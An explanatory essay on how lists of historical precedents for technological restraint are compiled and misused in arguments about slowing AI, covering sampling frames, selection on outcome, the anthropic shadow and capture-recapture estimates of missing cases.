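# Historical precedents for AI governance: why every list is incomplete and how to choose cases for analogy

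## What a list of precedents is, and four things it is used to argue

People who propose rules for advanced AI (systems at or beyond the present frontier, including possible systems that match or exceed people at most intellectual work) have little direct experience to go on, and many of them turn to history. They list earlier cases in which governments, scientists or companies dealt with a dangerous or disputed technology, such as the nuclear weapons treaties or biologists' 1974 pause on some gene-splicing experiments. They use these cases to argue about what can or should happen with AI. The lists appear in research papers, course readings, newspaper columns and social-media threads. They overlap only in part, and their compilers draw very different kinds of conclusions from them.

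Lists of precedents matter most in the dispute over whether anyone can slow AI down at all. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, made that dispute more pressing by calling for slower gains in capability in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Sceptics think such calls are hopeless. In *Nothing Can Stop the AI Revolution* (2026), the economist Tyler Cowen recalls a friend asking what could stop or significantly slow the advance of AI. He answered, "Not much." The broader view that technology can't be stopped is older. In *The myth of technological inevitability*, Karpf quotes Andy Grove, then of the chipmaker Intel, from 1998: "Whatever can be done, will be done."

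The other side answers with a list, as Aaron Thierry (2026), a doctoral researcher at Cardiff University, did in a September 2026 thread. He listed the halt on gene splicing, the bans on human reproductive cloning, and the limited spread of nuclear weapons, which nine states have today, although President Kennedy had warned of 15 to 25 by the 1970s. He also listed the 1995 ban on blinding lasers, the supersonic airliner that the US Congress stopped funding in 1971, genetically modified crops in Europe, leaded petrol, the CFCs that damaged the ozone layer, and German nuclear power.

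Sceptics also compile lists of precedents. The technology writer Kevin Kelly, in *The Futility of Prohibition*, searched the last thousand years for large-scale bans on a technology and found about 40. Japan's shoguns outlawed the gun for a century and Ming China banned exploration ships for three centuries, but few other bans lasted as long, and Kelly concludes that prohibition only delays a technology. He and Thierry both accept that societies have refused technologies that some people wanted. They differ over how often this happens, how long it lasts and what it implies for the next technology, and a list of cases alone does not settle these questions.

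### The terms

A *case* is a bounded historical episode in which people governed, or failed to govern, a technology or a risk. The halt on gene splicing in 1974 and 1975 is a case, but "biotechnology" is too broad to be one. A case becomes a *precedent* when somebody cites it as a reason to expect or recommend something now, as Thierry does with the halt. The word has a stricter meaning in common-law countries, where a lower court must follow a higher court's earlier ruling on the same point of law, even if the judge thinks it unwise. No government or company has to follow what the biologists did in 1975, so their example is only as persuasive as the reasoning that connects it to the present.

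That reasoning is usually an *analogy*, an inference that two situations alike in some known respects will be alike in a further one. For example, someone might argue that reactors need a licence because an accident would harm people who never agreed to the risk, and that AI systems need one too because they could also harm such people. The past case is the analogy's *source* (here, reactor licensing), and the present situation is its *target* (the licensing of AI systems).

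Other arguments rest on counting. A *reference class* is a group of cases used to estimate how often something will happen in cases like a new one. An insurer who prices a 19-year-old's policy by the accident rate of drivers under 25 is using those drivers as the reference class. A *sampling frame* is an explicit rule or register that determines which cases could have entered a list, such as "every drug for which a company sought American approval between 1990 and 2000". Without a frame, a list depends on what its compiler happens to remember. The columnist in TechCentral.ie's *The great threat from artificial intelligence* could think only of "things like arms" as technologies subject to direct intervention, while Thierry's thread includes crops, petrol and airliners.

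Most of these lists concern *restraint*, meaning a decision to delay, limit or give up a technology that somebody had reason to pursue. This definition excludes products that were dropped because they failed. Ewan Morrison (2025) lists London's first electric cabs alongside human cloning among technologies that came to nothing, but by his own account the operators scrapped the cabs because they cost too much, broke down often and were slower than horses.

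### Possibility, frequency, cause and model

The modest use of a list is to argue that something is *possible* because it has happened before. One genuine case is enough, since a single exception refutes the claim that no valuable technology has ever been held back, however weak the other entries are. Sharpe's *What if we just…didn't build AGI?* argues this way. It concedes that its historical analogies are imperfect but maintains that they still prove that "inevitable" is a choice.

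Much depends on what counts as "genuine". The essay *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* lists biological weapons among restrained technologies but immediately notes that the Soviet Union signed the treaties and went on developing the weapons. A compiler who includes that case has to say what was restrained, perhaps open possession or use, since development was not. A sceptic can also fall back on a narrower claim, such as that nobody has held back a technology as profitable and as easy to copy as AI. The list then needs a case that matches AI in both respects, and Thierry's entry on blinding lasers no longer helps.

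Sceptics sometimes concede that containment is possible, apparently without noticing. A reviewer in Raspberry Pi magazine complains that Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, backs the claim that containment never works with "a handful of cherry-picked examples" and then names nuclear weapons as the only technology that anybody has successfully restricted. Suleyman defines *containment*, in a book extract that his publisher posted in 2025, as the ability to control, limit and, if need be, close down a technology at any stage. If containment has worked once, sceptics can claim only that it rarely works.

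A claim about frequency needs a sampling frame, because a frequency is the number of cases with the outcome divided by the number of cases in which it could have occurred. A list of examples gives only the first number. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022) lists ten kinds of technology that she guesses are valuable and that concern about safety or ethics has slowed, including nuclear energy, geoengineering and several branches of medical research. She adds as an eleventh item that many others probably belong there, but that she had no time to review them. The list is good evidence against the idea that restraint is unheard of. Supporting her further remark that deliberate slowing is "commonplace" would also require a count of the valuable technologies that nobody slowed.

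On the opposite side, the economist Robin Hanson groups AI with earlier big changes. In *This Time Is Always Different*, a 2026 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he writes that blocking such changes has "on average gone quite badly" for the regions that did it. He doesn't name any blocked changes or give a measure of how badly things went, so readers can't check the average.

Kelly comes closest to a frame. He counts only official injunctions against a specific technology by a nation, a culture or a religious group, and he says he took every case he could find. But his 40 cases in a thousand years don't fully support his conclusions. Bans may be rare because they fail, or because people seldom try them. His chart of how long bans lasted also leaves out every ban still in force. A ban that began in 1990 can appear only if it has already ended, so recent bans would look short even if bans lasted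 as long as ever.

Arguments about *cause* go further and name the factor that produced the outcome. Thierry makes one about CFCs. Manufacturers said for years that no workable alternative existed, then found one once a ban was on the way. The coming ban may have produced the substitute, but testing that would mean looking for industries that faced a ban and found no substitute, and for industries that found one when no ban was expected. Causal arguments need such contrasting cases, in which the supposed factor or the outcome differs while as much else as possible stays the same.

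The most ambitious use is to treat a case as a *model* and copy its institution. The familiar example is the proposal for an international AI agency patterned on the International Atomic Energy Agency, though Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. Anyone who proposes a model has to show that whatever made the institution work in the original case is also present in the new one, and a record of past successes can't substitute for that evidence. Thierry offers some evidence about how control would work for AI when he observes that frontier models need huge numbers of advanced chips, that only a handful of companies make them, and that the United States already restricts which countries can buy them.

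### One invented list, put to all four uses

Suppose a campaigner lists the following five cases, all of them invented. In each, scientists publicly warned about a technology before it came into wide use.

| Technology | What happened |
|---|---|
| Cattle hormone | A government banned it after it harmed test animals. Farmers who wanted the extra milk sued and lost, and the ban has held for forty years. |
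| Deafening weapon | Two rival states agreed not to build it and let each other's inspectors visit their test ranges. |
| Weedkiller | The makers withdrew it after workers fell ill. They had a newer product ready to sell. |
| High-speed ferry | Harbour boards refused it a licence because its wash wore away the shore. |
| Mood-altering implant | Surgeons stopped fitting it for two years, wrote safety rules and began again. |

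The cattle hormone case is enough by itself to show that a technology can be stopped. Farmers wanted the hormone and a company could make it, but a government decision kept it off the market. A critic may object that the weedkiller's makers merely changed products and that the implant came back after two years, but the campaigner can drop both cases without weakening this argument.

Now the campaigner writes that societies usually manage to restrain dangerous technologies. The list contains five successes because the campaigner went looking for them. If ten technologies provoked comparable alarm over the period, the rate of restraint is one half; if five hundred did, it is one per cent. Adding more successes to the list would not show which rate is right. The campaigner could instead estimate the rate from a register, by taking every product on which a national safety board opened a file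 in fifty years and recording how each one ended.

Next comes the claim that early warnings from scientists bring restraint about, since all five cases had one. Laid out as a table, the evidence looks like this:

| | Restraint followed | No restraint followed |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists warned early | 5 | unknown |
| Scientists did not warn early | unknown | unknown |

To learn whether warnings matter, one has to compare how often restraint followed a warning with how often it came about without one. Suppose a search turns up 95 technologies whose makers ignored an early warning. Together with the five cases on the original list, that makes 100 warnings, of which 5 led to restraint. If restraint also came about in 5 of every 100 cases without a warning, the warnings made no visible difference, even though every case on the original list had one. The comparison would still leave some doubt,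 because scientists may warn most readily about products that are easy to replace, and the ease of replacement may explain the restraint. A second cattle hormone, sold in the same country with the same benefit but no early warning, would be better evidence than another twenty successes of mixed kinds.

Last, the campaigner recommends that governments copy the inspections from the weapons treaty. Suppose those inspections worked because the weapon was loud and its builders could test it only on open ground, where inspectors could hardly miss it. A company can train an AI system inside a building. Unless inspectors can look for something equally hard to hide, governments could copy every clause of the treaty and still detect nothing. The one-line entry leaves out why the treaty held, which is the only part a model argument needs.

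### Who compiles such lists

Research groups compile lists of precedents, among them AI Impacts, which labels part of its own collection non-exhaustive and not yet investigated. Policy scholars compile them too. *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* (2022) covers cases from the Hague Conventions of 1899 and 1907 to the attempt after 1945 to put atomic energy under the United Nations. Campaigners want evidence that a ban is feasible, and they draw on a wide range of cases. *Can a technology really be stopped?*, from If Anyone Builds It, cites uranium enrichment, drug approval, housing construction and the licensing exams that American states require of hair stylists. It calls much of this regulation excessive, but cites it as proof that people can impede technology when they choose to. Some lists also draw on others. Sharpe's essay, written after a twelve-week course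 on AI safety, refers readers to three existing collections for more examples. When the same case appears on several lists, they may therefore all be repeating one compiler's choice.

Course designers compile lists for teaching, and their choices decide which cases many newcomers meet first. The training organisation BlueDot publishes one, AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*. It reprints passages from five works:

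- a study of early attempts to control nuclear technology, chiefly from 1943 to 1951
- Rosenthal and Stern (2019) on the treaties and controls against the spread of nuclear weapons
- Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) on why some weapons bans succeed and others fail
- a paper on how armed forces adopted electricity
- Cass Sunstein (2007) on the Montreal Protocol, which largely eliminated ozone-depleting chemicals, and the Kyoto Protocol, which did little to curb greenhouse gases.

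The editors' only explanation for choosing these five case studies is that they are "arguably informative for AI governance". They give no rule for inclusion and mention no rejected candidates. Gene splicing and cloning, which come first in Thierry's thread, are absent. The study of early nuclear control explains its choice more fully. It gives three reasons for using the nuclear case: policymakers took the technology's power seriously from the start, many people saw it as a threat to human existence, and rival states were racing to build it. It then discusses at length where the analogy to AI fails.

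The compilation is strongest on cause, because several of its authors compare successes with failures. Scharre notes that Germany and Britain refrained from gassing each other in the Second World War but tried and failed to spare each other's civilians from bombing. Each could retaliate in kind with either weapon, so fear of retaliation cannot by itself explain the difference. Scharre's explanation is that "no gas" is a simple rule, while limits on bombing were matters of degree. He also contrasts this restraint with Japan's use of chemical weapons against China, which could not retaliate in kind. Neither comparison isolates a single cause, since bombing and gas also differed in military value, which Scharre himself calls decisive. Sunstein similarly compares the ozone and climate treaties, which dealt with similar global problems. The United States stood to gain from the ozone controls even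 if no other country complied, but to lose from the climate controls even if all of them did.

In his list, Thierry credits treaties and export controls with keeping the number of nuclear-armed states small. Rosenthal and Stern add alliances, which gave countries such as Japan less reason to want a bomb of their own, as well as sanctions and inspections, and they acknowledge that the explanation may differ from state to state. All of these explanations are compatible with there being nine nuclear-armed states. The electricity paper uses its case to predict that AI's military effects will be broad and slow to arrive, much as the US Navy took about fifteen years to integrate the radio. It does not concern an attempt to hold anything back. The five readings are very different from one another and were not selected by any rule, so a student can learn a good deal from them about why particular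 agreements held or failed, but cannot work out how often agreements hold.

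## Cases that leave no record

A compiler with a strict rule for inclusion and unlimited time would still miss some cases, because nothing about them survives to be found. Engineers drop ideas without writing down why, and governments keep some decisions secret. A disaster that somebody averts may never enter a count of disasters, and a catastrophe that killed everyone would leave nobody to record it. (Compilers also pass over well-documented cases, for instance by choosing cases for how they ended, but that is a separate problem.)

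### Technologies that people considered and dropped

*Paths Untaken* (Maas 2022), an essay for the legal forum Verfassungsblog, surveys technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built, and considers their implications for AI. In an online comment, Matthijs Maas said the survey covered about 160 candidate cases, many of which needed much more investigation. His published examples include both delays and deliberate refusals. He gives six kinds of reason for the delays, only some of which involve anyone choosing restraint.

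| Reason for the delay | Maas's example | Did anybody hold back? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody saw the opportunity | The flying shuttle, introduced in 1733 after five thousand years of weaving | No |
| Doubt about the law | Mechanised sawmills in England, which many people wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed | Yes, by mistake |
| Local taste | American electric cars, which lost out to petrol cars with a more masculine image (an explanation that others dispute) | No, buyers preferred a rival |
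| Government policy | The Tokugawa shoguns' ban on firearms in Japan | Yes |
| Infighting | India's nuclear weapons programme and the early Soviet missile force | Doubtful |
| Earlier technical choices | Neural networks, after early hardware and funding favoured another approach to AI | No |

Maas says the Tokugawa ban lasted 250 years. Kelly includes the same ban in his list of prohibitions but says it lasted one century, so compilers can disagree even about a famous case.

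The deliberate refusals fit the definition of restraint better. The physicist Edward Teller planned ten-gigaton nuclear weapons, about 670,000 times the power of the Hiroshima bomb, and nobody built them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up "death dust", a radiological weapon. A Soviet committee stopped OGAS, an early plan for a kind of internet. States undertook or considered some 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them.

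Maas thinks even this survey may undercount cases of restraint, because he could include only publicly documented ones. People may have considered and dropped many other technologies without leaving clear records. Sometimes a technology's absence today gives nobody a reason to suspect that it was ever a real possibility. In other cases a record exists, but later readers mistake the decision to drop a technology for a sound judgement that it could not work. He adds that people remember new weapons and failed arms control more readily than technologies that were never built, and concludes that they probably underestimate how often restraint has happened.

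This is a good argument that there were more cases of restraint than the records show, but a weaker one that the rate of restraint was higher. Missing records also hide debates in which somebody raised a worry, colleagues overruled it and the work went ahead. Suppose the archives show 40 technologies that people seriously considered stopping, 10 of which they stopped. If another 90 such debates left no record, and 10 of those ended in restraint, the true number of cases of restraint is twice the recorded one, but the rate falls from 25 per cent to about 15. Nobody knows whether the unrecorded debates ended in restraint more or less often than the recorded ones.

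### Whether there was anything to restrain

Sceptics complain instead that many of the technologies on such lists would never have worked or made money. Maas grants this for part of his list. In some cases the people in charge seem to have thought the technology unworkable, too expensive or redundant. In others, political instability, infighting or diplomatic haggling stopped it. He sees genuine concern about risks, treaties, international standing or public pressure in only "a few cases". His list includes a ten-year programme to develop "machines that think", which DARPA, the US military's research agency, ended in the early 1990s to put the money into more applied computing. That decision looks more like a judgement about what would work than like caution.

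AI Impacts met the same difficulty in three cases it studied in more depth: geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. According to its *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, geoengineering could bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year at a cost a thousandth as large. But it is often unclear who could have collected such sums. Earlier covid vaccines would have saved many lives, yet Pfizer and Moderna might have earned little extra from them, because demand was not changing that quickly. AI Impacts calls this uncertainty the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show strong resistance to temptation.

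Restraint can also affect whether a technology is viable. Nuclear plants at first became cheaper as companies built more of them. From about 1970, regulation and public opposition reduced construction, so companies had fewer chances to learn how to build plants cheaply. Nuclear power is now uncompetitive in many places, and somebody who looked only at today's prices could conclude that the technology had failed on its own. Opponents of geoengineering likewise point to the lack of evidence that it is safe, but their opposition has blocked even small experiments that might provide it. To tell restraint from failure, a historian needs to know what the decision-makers believed at the time and what they stood to gain, and undocumented cases leave no evidence of either.

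### Secret decisions and prevented disasters

Secrecy can make a list undercount or overcount cases of restraint. If a government cancels a weapon and keeps the records secret, the list will omit that case. A list may also wrongly include a weapon that a government publicly renounced but secretly kept working on, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons. Companies keep secrets too, and while some governments open their archives after thirty years, few companies do.

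Prevented disasters are also hard to count because, when a safety measure works, nobody can be sure what would have happened without it. *The Anti-Preparedness Paradox*, a post on a personal website, describes two civilisations. One detects incoming asteroids and deflects them, while the other does nothing. As long as the second is lucky, neither suffers an impact and both consider their strategy a success, so counting impacts wouldn't show which one had prevented them.

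A historian could count the deflections instead, since somebody had to detect each asteroid before deflecting it. The same approach works for any near miss that someone logged. It fails for a rule that keeps people from attempting something dangerous, because nobody can list the accidents they would have had. The drawbacks of such a rule are just as hard to see. AI Impacts observes that regulators take the blame if they approve something that goes badly but face no consequences for rejecting something good.

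### The anthropic shadow

Some catastrophes would have left nobody to record them. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that this makes the past look safer than it was. The paper mainly discusses natural hazards such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes, whose frequency scientists estimate from traces like craters and ash. If a 100-kilometre asteroid had struck within the last million years, nobody would be here to find its crater, so the paper argues that the absence of such a crater doesn't show that such impacts are rare.

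Their simplest model has two numbers. *P* is the chance of a catastrophe in some period, and *Q* is the chance that humanity survives it. People can be alive afterwards either because no catastrophe happened, with probability 1 − *P*, or because they lived through one, with probability *PQ*. Among the histories that have survivors, the share containing a catastrophe is

*PQ* / (1 − *P* + *PQ*).

If *P* is 0.5 and *Q* is 0.1, this comes to 0.05 / 0.55, or 1 in 11. The real chance, 1 in 2, is 5.5 times as high. This ratio grows without limit as *Q* approaches zero, so they conclude that people should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for events certain to extinguish humanity.

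Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that this neglects part of the evidence. He agrees that survivors tend to have seen fewer catastrophes than the true chance would suggest. But their survival is also evidence that catastrophes are rare, and he shows that the two effects cancel.

In a hypothetical example, 100,000 quiet planets each have a 1 in 11 chance of a supervolcanic eruption per period, and 100,000 violent planets each have a 1 in 2 chance. An eruption on either kind kills everyone nine times out of ten. After eleven periods, about 39,100 quiet planets and 139 violent ones still have inhabitants. Of these, about 3,855 quiet planets and 54 violent ones have had exactly one eruption. Inhabitants who find one eruption in their past should therefore bet on quiet at roughly 70 to 1, and the frequency they observe, 1 in 11, is a good estimate of their risk. That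 history is more common among surviving violent planets (39 per cent) than among surviving quiet ones (10 per cent), but so few violent planets survive that nearly all the planets with it are quiet.

Thomas traces the mistake to a misleading comparison with fishing. Someone who uses a net with six-inch holes learns nothing about small fish from catching none. But if she knows that the maker designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, the wide holes are evidence that the pond has no small fish, even though the net could not have caught one.

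*Against Anthropic Shadow*, a forum essay, makes a similar case using catastrophes that turn the sky green instead of killing people, then considers two assumptions that could rescue the original argument. The first, that people should never treat their own survival as evidence, fails in a version of Russian roulette. A player picks one of two guns at random, knowing that one fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. A player who survives the first round has good reason to keep the same gun for the second. The second assumption requires a very large number of inhabited planets and a rule that people compare themselves only with observers at the same point in their own planet's history. The essay calls this rule arbitrary. A commenter objected that the calculation should include only the histories people could have observed, but later withdrew the objection. Thomas expects continuing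 controversy over how people should reason about which observer they are.

A list of governed risks can't include a failure that killed everyone. If Thomas is right, this omission is no reason to discount the survivals on the list, although a short run of survivals is still weak evidence that the risk was low. If the chance of catastrophe were 1 per cent each year, humanity would still have about a 45 per cent chance of surviving eighty years, which is roughly how long nuclear weapons have existed.

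### Estimating how many cases are missing

Ecologists can estimate how many animals they have not seen. They catch some, tag them, release them and later make a second catch. The share of tagged animals in the second catch indicates how much of the population the first one covered. *Capture-Recapture Estimators in Epidemiology* explains that lists can replace catches, with a case on two lists counting as a recaptured animal.

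Suppose one compiler lists 40 cases of restraint, another lists 30, and 12 appear on both lists. The first compiler found 12 of the second's 30 cases, or 40 per cent. If she found the same share of all cases, her 40 entries are 40 per cent of the total:

40 × 30 / 12 = 100.

Together the lists name 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 distinct cases, so about 42 are missing.

*Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026), a paper on deaths in the Gaza conflict, sets out four assumptions behind this calculation: the population stays the same between the lists, every member has the same chance of being listed and that chance is not close to zero, the lists are independent, and nobody makes errors in matching entries. Lists of precedents are likely to violate most of these assumptions.

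Unequal fame does particular damage. Imagine that there are really 200 cases, 20 famous and 180 obscure. Each of two compilers has a 90 per cent chance of finding any given famous case and a 10 per cent chance of finding any given obscure one. They work separately and never compare notes. On average, their lists look like this:

| | True number | On each list | On both lists | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
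| Famous cases | 20 | 18 | 16.2 | 20 |
| Obscure cases | 180 | 18 | 1.8 | 180 |
| All cases together | 200 | 36 | 18 | 72 |

The combined estimate is 36 × 36 / 18 = 72, little more than a third of the true total of 200. The two lists name 54 distinct cases, so the compilers would believe they had missed 18 when they had missed 146. Both compilers know the famous cases, so their lists overlap heavily, which lowers the estimate. *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024) warns that assuming every case has an equal chance of being listed can bias an estimate in arbitrary ways.

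Estimating the numbers of famous and obscure cases separately would give the right answer here. *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size* (2021) develops a version of this method that requires two lists to be independent only among similar cases. But the estimate for the obscure cases depends on an average overlap of 1.8. If two lists of 18 obscure cases happened to share one, the estimate would be 324, and if they shared three, it would be 108.

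Real compilers also read each other. Researchers on AI Impacts' *resisted technological temptations project* look for candidates by brainstorming, asking other people and searching related writing, and Maas has posted links to his own list in reply to people working on similar subjects. Epidemiologists face the same problem. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* points out that the hospital practitioners who code a diagnosis for France's hospital database are often also responsible for notifying the other sources. This kind of dependence makes a case on one list more likely to be on another, so the estimated total is too low. Negative dependence, where a case on one list is less likely to be on another, makes the estimate too high, so it isn't a reliable minimum either. If the second compiler in the first example had deliberately avoided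 cases that others had covered, and only 4 of her 30 had overlapped, the estimate would have been 300 instead of 100.

Entries in the two collections are also hard to match. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* has a single entry for various weapons that some countries gave up, while the abandoned nuclear programmes in Maas's survey could count as one case or as at least sixteen. Maas attributes the end of Excalibur, an American project for missile defence in space, to concerns about risk and treaty commitments, but AI Impacts lists it separately from its cases of resisted temptation, in a group that also includes the "AI winters".

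A third list would help somewhat, because it would make it possible to test whether the lists are independent. *Estimating the number of injection drug users in greater Victoria, Canada* notes that this can't be tested with only two. But *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield, 2021) shows that every such estimate depends on an untestable assumption about how unlisted cases relate to listed ones. Models that fit the same lists equally well can give arbitrarily different totals. The paper advises against producing any estimate when nobody can justify an assumption.

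Simulations can show how large the error is, because the researcher knows the true total. In *On the transmission of texts*, Camps, Randon-Furling and Godreau (2026) simulated the copying and loss of medieval manuscripts, then applied Chao1, a formula that ecologists use to estimate the number of unseen species from how many turn up only once or twice. Chao1 gave an upper limit of 87 to 90 per cent for the share of works that had survived. The true share was 42 to 66 per cent, so the limit was correct but up to about twice the true figure. The formula did better on the real manuscripts, whose copies followed a different pattern. It did badly in the simulations because a large share of the works had almost no chance of appearing in the sample. A technology abandoned without any written record has no chance of entering a list, so comparing more lists will not reveal it.

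## Cases chosen because of how they ended

A compiler who searches for technologies that people stopped will miss the ones that went ahead. Social scientists call this *selection on the outcome*, or on the "dependent variable", meaning whatever a study sets out to explain. Unlike the gaps left by lost records, it affects famous cases too, and compilers can reduce it. The five invented cases, from the cattle hormone to the implant, couldn't show whether early warnings from scientists matter because they were selected this way. A sceptic's list of failed bans has the same weakness.

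### Labour repression and growth

In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, the political scientist Barbara Geddes (1990) tested the claim, then accepted by many scholars of development, that poor countries grow faster when their governments keep workers under control. The evidence came from Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, which had all grown very fast and had weak or captive trade unions. Scholars offered plausible reasons for a link, such as that a cheap and quiet workforce attracts foreign investors. But they had picked the five countries for their growth and had not checked whether slow-growing countries repressed workers too.

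Geddes checked this against nearly all the developing countries for which the World Bank had data, leaving out a few kinds, such as communist states and countries with long civil wars. Using the US State Department's human rights reports, she scored each country from 1 (free unions and frequent strikes, as in India) to 4 (illegal or state-run unions, or severe violence against workers, as in Syria). She then compared the scores with growth in income per head from 1960 to 1982.

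| Countries examined | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|
| The five usual examples | All grew fast and all were fairly repressive |
| East Asia | More repressive countries grew faster, and repression accounts for 56 per cent of the variation in growth |
| Developing countries in general | More repressive countries grew slightly slower, and repression accounts for 7 per cent of the variation |

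The East Asian result is misleading because the region as a whole grew by 5.2 per cent a year, against 2.2 per cent in Latin America and 1.0 per cent in Africa. Choosing countries from East Asia therefore means choosing fast growers, perhaps unintentionally. Compilers of precedents can also select by outcome if they take only technologies covered by an international treaty, since a treaty usually means governments had already agreed to some limit.

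The five usual examples could not have supported the theory, but Geddes doesn't claim to have refuted it, because an analysis with more factors might still find an effect.

### Two hundred alarming technologies

Suppose that 200 technologies alarmed experts over some period, and that governments or companies restrained 40 of them. The public had opposed 32 of those 40 beforehand, and also opposed 128 of the 160 that went ahead. Both figures are 80 per cent, so the technologies the public opposed were no more likely to be restrained than the others. A campaigner who studied only the 40 restrained technologies would miss this and could conclude that public opposition was decisive.

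| | Restrained | Went ahead | Total | Rate of restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public opposition | 32 | 128 | 160 | 20% |
| No public opposition | 8 | 32 | 40 | 20% |
| All | 40 | 160 | 200 | 20% |

An alarming technology had a one in five chance of restraint whether or not the public opposed it.

The campaigner's 40 successes are compatible with opposition that helps, does nothing or backfires, because they would look the same regardless of how often the public opposed the 160 technologies that went ahead. If the public had opposed only 64 of those, restraint would have followed in 32 of 96 cases with opposition (33 per cent) and in 8 of 104 without it (8 per cent), a fourfold difference. If the public had opposed 152, the rate would have been 17 per cent with opposition and 50 per cent without, as might happen if protests made companies more stubborn.

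A sceptic who collects only failures has the same problem. In the version where opposition goes with a fourfold higher rate, he could still list 64 protests that achieved nothing.

As with the scientists' warnings, a third factor could mislead even someone with the full table. If people protest mainly against the most profitable technologies, which are also the hardest to stop, the protests might be helping even if the two rates are equal.

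### The AI Impacts list

AI Impacts collects cases of what it calls "resisted technological temptations", all of which belong in the "restrained" column. A case qualifies if somebody might have expected to gain substantial value from a technology but held back because of concerns about harm to others. This definition excludes cases with any other explanation, so concern for others explains every entry on the list.

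AI Impacts has a separate group for large opportunities that people missed for other reasons, including the delay in nuclear weapons research early in the Second World War. Those technologies were also not pursued, at least for a time. The collection has no group for technologies that went ahead despite serious concern about other people.

Yet the project asks under what circumstances such concerns can overcome large incentives, and that question requires a comparison with cases in which the incentives won. The search method doesn't supply one. After gathering candidates by brainstorming, asking around and reading, the researchers choose a "promising" one and work through a standard set of questions about it. People are likely to think first of clear and well-known refusals, and a promising example is one that seems to fit the definition. The three investigated cases are:

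| Technology | Estimated value forgone | Resisted since | Explanation given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | 1974, when somebody first proposed it | Scientists and environmental groups opposed the necessary experiments |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | 1964, 1987 or 2011, depending on the country | Political decisions, local protests that grew into national movements, and accidents |
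| Human challenge trials of vaccines | $1–10 trillion and 100,000 to 1 million lives for covid-19 | 1974 | Ethics boards that take blame for harm but get no credit for benefits |

Another eleven candidates have yet to be investigated: CFCs, nanotechnology, airships, genetic engineering of humans, scientific studies that ethics or privacy rules prevented, recreational drugs, dietary restrictions, genetically modified crops, nuclear explosives for construction, fracking and various weapons. Some may turn out not to be cases of restraint. Airships, for example, had to compete with aeroplanes. But investigating all eleven would only make the "restrained" column more accurate.

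From the three cases, AI Impacts concludes that social norms can strongly discourage a technology, especially alongside enforceable rules, and that scientists have unusual influence at an early stage. It also suggests that accidents and scandals shape attitudes for decades. Opponents of nuclear power still cite the Fukushima disaster, and opponents of challenge trials cite the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated. The post acknowledges that opponents may instead cite memorable events whatever their real reasons, and it does not claim to know how much each explanation contributes. It also describes its own writing as "somewhat more confident than my beliefs."

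The history of nuclear power includes a useful contrasting case. After the Chernobyl accident of 1986, Italians voted against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum, while France, where AI Impacts finds the technology much more acceptable, kept its reactors. People in both countries had heard the same news, so the accident can't by itself explain what Italy did. It may still have mattered in combination with something France lacked. The lessons about norms and scientists need similar tests, using technologies that went ahead despite strong disapproval or objections from leading scientists.

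### The AI Resist List

The AI Resist List, a database that the journalist Karen Hao and several research groups launched in May 2026, collects acts of resistance to the companies that build large AI systems. It selects cases by what people did, not by how they ended. In her announcement, quoted in *Karen Hao's AI Resist List* (spitevillage, 2026), Hao gives the total as roughly 30 examples and eight "Possible Futures".

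*The World Is Already Resisting AI* (Molnar, 2026) describes many of the entries. In New Mexico, a legal group sued a county over its approval of a huge data centre. A Japanese union petitioned to make IBM disclose the data its AI used to help set wages, and the case ended with agreements in the union's favour. In Chile, residents of a district on the edge of Santiago spent 12 hours answering 25,000 prompts in place of a chatbot. They wanted users to think about the resources chatbots use and weren't trying to stop anything.

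These cases belong in the "public opposition" row of the table. A good sample of that row could show how often opposition succeeds, if its compilers recorded every outcome and ignored outcomes when choosing entries. The AI Resist List's compilers write on its front page that it is "not meant to be comprehensive" and that they chose movements to illustrate different approaches. Ruth and Meyers (2026), who both worked on the project, call it a "curated journalistic resource" in *Tech Futures* and say that it is meant to provide inspiration and hope. A compiler with that aim has reason to prefer a lively campaign to one that faded.

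The compilers also contacted every group beforehand and left out any that did not consent. They made one exception, for a person they couldn't reach whose lawsuit documented the details. Requiring consent protects people who may face retaliation, but a campaign that collapsed may have nobody left to ask. Geddes describes the same problem among states. If sixteenth-century states that failed to adopt some military innovation lost their wars and disappeared, every state that survived into the eighteenth century would have it. Even a random sample of the survivors could not show that the innovation mattered.

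The list also includes entries that aren't attempts to restrain AI, so its length doesn't measure the number of such attempts. Its categories come from the paper *Resisting, Refusing, Reclaiming, Reimagining*, which covers a wide range of challenges to the idea that AI is inevitable. One of the alternatives on the list is a speech-recognition tool for the Māori language, which is itself an AI system.

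The list does show that people in many countries contest the way companies build and use AI. Molnar doesn't claim that resistance always succeeds, but she concludes from the list that AI is "neither an unstoppable force nor beyond democratic contestation". The examples are better evidence that people can contest AI than that they can stop it. The settlement with IBM shows that a union can win concessions over one use of AI, but not that it can slow the technology's development.

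### Deciding which non-events count

The usual remedy is to add *negative cases*, which here are technologies that went ahead although people could have restrained them. In the invented example, a researcher wouldn't have to study all 160 of them, but could draw 40 at random and count how many the public had opposed. If the public had opposed about 32, the same share as among the restrained technologies, opposition would seem to make no difference. The researcher couldn't use this method to estimate the overall rate of restraint, because he or she decided how many cases of each kind to study.

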